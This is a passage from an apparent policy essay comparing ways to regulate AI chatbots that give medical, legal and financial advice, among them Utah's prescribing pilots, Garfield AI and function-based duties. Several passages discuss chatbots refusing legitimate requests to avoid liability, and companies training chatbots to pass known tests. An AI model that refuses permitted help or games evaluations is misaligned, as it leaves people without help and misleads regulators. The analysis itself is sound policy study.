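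The state refused the next day, saying that doctors were still approving every renewal, medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the board's role was advisory. The first point addressed the immediate safety concern but not the board's objection to later phases, in which no doctor would see a renewal before the patient received it. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board, urging it to press for strong safeguards. The board and the AI office have since formed a working group that reviews new proposals.

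Utah's agreement with Doctronic cannot settle whether the company also needs FDA permission. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) leaves federal law in force and makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits. Doctronic's executives, who regard their service as medical practice, would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA permission.

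Several law professors think federal device law applies. Payne (2026), in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*, reports Chris Robertson of Boston University's view that software that practises medicine can still be a medical device. Daniel Aaron of the University of Utah argues that the exceptions for some software do not cover autonomous AI. Their position seems stronger, since the FDA's own guidance treats software that gives patients treatment recommendations as a device. But Bressman points to a bill in Congress that would allow AI to prescribe with a state's approval, which suggests the law is at least unsettled. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

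Liability is also uncertain. Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, and Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company would be responsible for a mistake as a prescribing doctor would be. In phase three, renewals that a doctor never read could put that doctor's licence at risk.

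Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months. The AI office gives the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and can grant up to two one-year extensions. Its FAQ still lists Doctronic among the renewal pilots but does not announce an extension. Utah has also authorised other companies, including Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, mentions about 40 new proposals and lists a physician-style licence, with a "digital residency", as one long-term option.

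Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its AI can issue initial prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the app treats adults with non-severe acne, using only creams and other topical medicines. Two doctors must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. To move past this stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

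These pilots may help people who would otherwise go without a prescription, but they are a weak test of displacement. A patient who loses access to Doctronic cannot renew a blood pressure prescription through ChatGPT. A pilot with a therapy chatbot would be a better test, because its users could easily switch to ChatGPT.

### Licensing the firm

A state can also license the firm and hold it responsible for whatever mix of people and software it uses. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, suggests that regulators certify particular ways of working with AI as well as the professional. Pilots already need a separate rating for certain aircraft in addition to a licence.

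In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI as a law firm. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process. Its software drafts letters and court documents, at prices from a few pounds for a simple reminder letter. The regulator checked how the firm would control quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The software needs the client's approval before each step and may not propose case law, an area where AI systems are notorious for inventing citations.

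Named solicitors remain accountable for Garfield's output, and the firm must carry insurance. Its clients therefore have most of the protections that clients of an ordinary law firm have, including someone to complain to. The regulator can also examine the whole system, whereas a board disciplining a lawyer learns mainly about the case in front of it.

The objection is that a few solicitors cannot meaningfully supervise software that handles thousands of claims. Reading every letter would make the service expensive, and reading only a sample would miss some errors. A regulator could set the sample size and require the firm to stop when errors pass a limit. That works better for debt claims, where many cases are alike, than for divorce or immigration.

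American regulators already treat automated investment advisers (robo-advisers) in this way. These services ask about a customer's income, goals and tolerance for risk, then choose a portfolio. The firm must generally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state, and it owes its customers a fiduciary duty, meaning that it must act in their interest. Using an algorithm does not reduce that duty. In 2017 SEC staff advised firms to make sure that their questionnaires gathered enough information to support suitable advice. Gathering too little information is also the weakness that makes chatbots risky for insomnia.

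In 2022 the SEC enforced these duties against three Schwab companies, which agreed to pay $187 million over a robo-adviser that kept part of customers' money in cash. The SEC found that Schwab's own analysis showed the cash would lower customers' returns under most market conditions, and that Schwab had not told them. Schwab settled without admitting or denying the findings. No single human adviser had given the bad advice, so the problem would have been hard to address by disciplining only individuals.

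Most American states do not let non-lawyers own law firms, but Utah and Arizona have tested licensing firms to provide legal services. Utah began authorising new kinds of legal provider under supervision in 2020, and Arizona started licensing firms with non-lawyer owners in 2021. LegalZoom, which had spent years defending itself against claims of unlicensed practice, obtained an Arizona licence.

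Utah asked providers to report complaints about three types of harm: a wrong legal result, a failure to use one's legal rights, and paying for an unnecessary service. Early research from Stanford Law School found few complaints of harm in either state. This is only mildly reassuring because clients often cannot recognise bad legal advice. If only one harmed client in 50 complained, ten complaints would mean 500 harmed clients. Lawyers also delivered much of the work, so a low complaint rate is weak evidence about software working alone. A regulator could learn more by having lawyers review a random sample of cases, including those where the client was satisfied.

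Firm licences reduce displacement only if the licensed service is cheap and useful enough to compete. Garfield may manage this, because a business with an unpaid invoice wants to recover its money, not just understand the law. But English law reserves only certain legal work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people and firms, so ChatGPT can give general legal advice in England without authorisation. American law defines an investment adviser as someone who gives advice about securities as a business and for pay, and courts have not settled when that would include a general-purpose chatbot.

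### Restricting a product to people with credentials

The rules for prescription drugs combine product and professional regulation most completely. The FDA decides whether a drug may go on sale, and a licensed prescriber decides whether it suits the patient. Sleepio and UpDoc, the apps for insomnia and diabetes, are regulated the same way, and Vermont lets therapists prescribe authorised software. The regulator doesn't have to make the product safe for everybody, because a trained professional decides which patients should use it.

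Companies can impose similar limits without a law. OpenEvidence, an AI search tool that answers clinical questions, offers full access to doctors and other professionals who verify their credentials. But patients can put the same questions to ChatGPT, so the limit doesn't control who gets medical advice from AI.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful general-purpose model, only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Access depended on Anthropic's invitation rather than an occupational licence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

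Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company had moved from restricting users to restricting requests. A similar design for health could let anyone ask how an epilepsy drug works but show a schedule for reducing the dose only to a verified doctor. But a patient who had already run out of medication might need the schedule urgently and have no doctor available.

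Limits on one company's model do not control other models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers using cheap open models, which they can run on their own computers, and illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Restricting access can therefore still be worthwhile if defenders use the extra time to fix their systems, although attackers will eventually get similar abilities.

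The case for restricting access is weaker for everyday advice. Anthropic could hold back Mythos Preview because few other models could do the same work. Dozens of chatbots can already suggest a sleep schedule or explain how to answer a debt claim, and a person with insomnia gains nothing by waiting seven months. If legislators required credentials for a therapy chatbot but left ChatGPT open to everyone, they would probably push more people to ChatGPT and make those who still wanted the therapy chatbot pay for an appointment.

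Requiring credentials makes more sense where the professional adds a check that the product cannot make, or controls something scarce. A doctor can examine a patient before prescribing software for depression, and an insurer may pay for the software only if a doctor prescribes it. But the restriction protects patients only if they can see a doctor and have a reason to prefer the prescribed product to a free chatbot.

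### Duties for any chatbot that does a profession's work

The remaining option is to regulate a chatbot by what it does, whatever its maker claims. Utah's mental health chatbot law and New York's companion law already partly do this, mainly by requiring disclosure and crisis referrals. A broader law could require every company whose chatbot regularly gives personal medical or legal advice to test that advice, report serious harm and fix known faults.

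New York Senate Bill S7263, introduced in 2025, is stricter. It would make a chatbot's owner liable for damage from a substantive answer that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. A company could no longer avoid regulation with a disclaimer telling users that they are talking to a machine, but it would have a strong reason to refuse to answer. OpenAI would risk a lawsuit by helping a tenant respond to an eviction notice, and would face no comparable penalty for refusing.

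Professional work is hard to define because people mix it with ordinary conversation. The Cicero Institute's bill defines it broadly, covering any service that people "reasonably" use for clinical functions aimed at a specific patient, from interpreting symptoms to recommending treatment. That would often include ChatGPT, but the bill exempts most of those uses. A conversation can also turn from wellness to treatment in a single message, such as when someone who has been complaining about work adds that he hasn't slept for three nights.

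Software could try to detect such moments, but many of its flags would be wrong because most conversations are about something else. Suppose that 2,000 out of a million conversations contain a request for personal treatment advice. A detector that catches 90 percent of them finds 1,800. If it also flags 1 percent of the other conversations, it adds 9,980 false alarms, so about 85 percent of its flags are wrong.

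The harm from those mistakes depends on what the law requires the chatbot to do after a flag. Asking 9,980 unnecessary questions about users' health would be a minor annoyance, but refusing to answer would deny thousands of people help with homework, novels or worries about a relative. Legislators could therefore apply light duties widely and reserve stricter ones, such as blocking an answer, for a short list of dangerous tasks.

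Combined regimes could also attach most duties to the company instead of to each conversation. A company would have to test its chatbot for medical advice if more than a set number of users sought such advice each month. OpenAI and Anthropic have analysed what people use their chatbots for, so they could estimate this number without giving a regulator anyone's messages. However, a threshold would exempt small companies, including some whose chatbots might be more dangerous than ChatGPT.

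The tests should measure unhelpful refusals as well as bad advice, so that a company cannot pass by refusing everybody. For insomnia, a regulator could use 200 simulated users who all ask for a sleep schedule. Half would have a history of seizures or mania that they mention only if asked. The regulator would count how often the chatbot gave these users a schedule without asking about their history, and how often it refused to help the others. Simulated users do not behave exactly like real ones, so the regulator would also need reports of actual harm.

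These tests would not suit emergencies such as an opioid overdose, when questions about medical history waste time. Companies might also train their chatbots to do well on known tests without improving elsewhere, which is a reason to change the scenarios regularly. In the United States, any rule that controlled what a chatbot may say could face a free-speech challenge. A duty to test and report results would probably be easier to defend than a ban on particular answers.

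Function-based duties would make it less harmful for clients to move to chatbots, even if they didn't stop clients from moving, and would also protect people who never had a professional. In the earlier hypothetical model, when 80 percent of deterred clients turned to a chatbot that harmed 10 users in 1,000, the rule on professionals harmed 16 more people than it protected. If testing reduced the chatbot's harm rate to 8 in 1,000 and nothing else changed, 16 fewer people would be harmed with the rule than without it. But if the chatbot became safer only by refusing requests, some of those clients would get no help, and the benefit would shrink or disappear for people with serious problems.

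### How the four compare

| Regime | Trigger | Who is bound | Coverage of general-purpose chatbots | Cost to access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the AI system | The system performs clinical work that requires a licence | The company that runs it, and any supervising clinicians | Poor under the Cicero and ALEC bills, which exempt most advice to patients | Low in Utah's acne pilot; higher if doctors check every case |
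| Licence for the firm | The firm offers regulated services | The firm and its responsible professionals | Usually none, unless the company offers a regulated service | Low for routine work such as small debts |
| Credentialed access | Someone wants to use or obtain a restricted product | The seller and the credentialed user | None, unless the restriction covers the chatbot itself | Often an appointment; some people cannot get one |
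| Function-based duties | The chatbot does a profession's work, whatever its maker claims | The company behind the chatbot | Good, if the definition is broad enough | Little or no fee, but possibly more refusals |

A state can combine licences with product rules. It could require every widely used chatbot that gives health advice, including free ones, to pass basic tests, and offer a licence to companies that want their AI to prescribe or to bill insurers. Those companies would accept closer supervision in return for permission to do more. The order also matters, because if the state introduced demanding licences first and left general-purpose chatbots until later, careful companies would pay for tests while their users could still leave for an untested chatbot.
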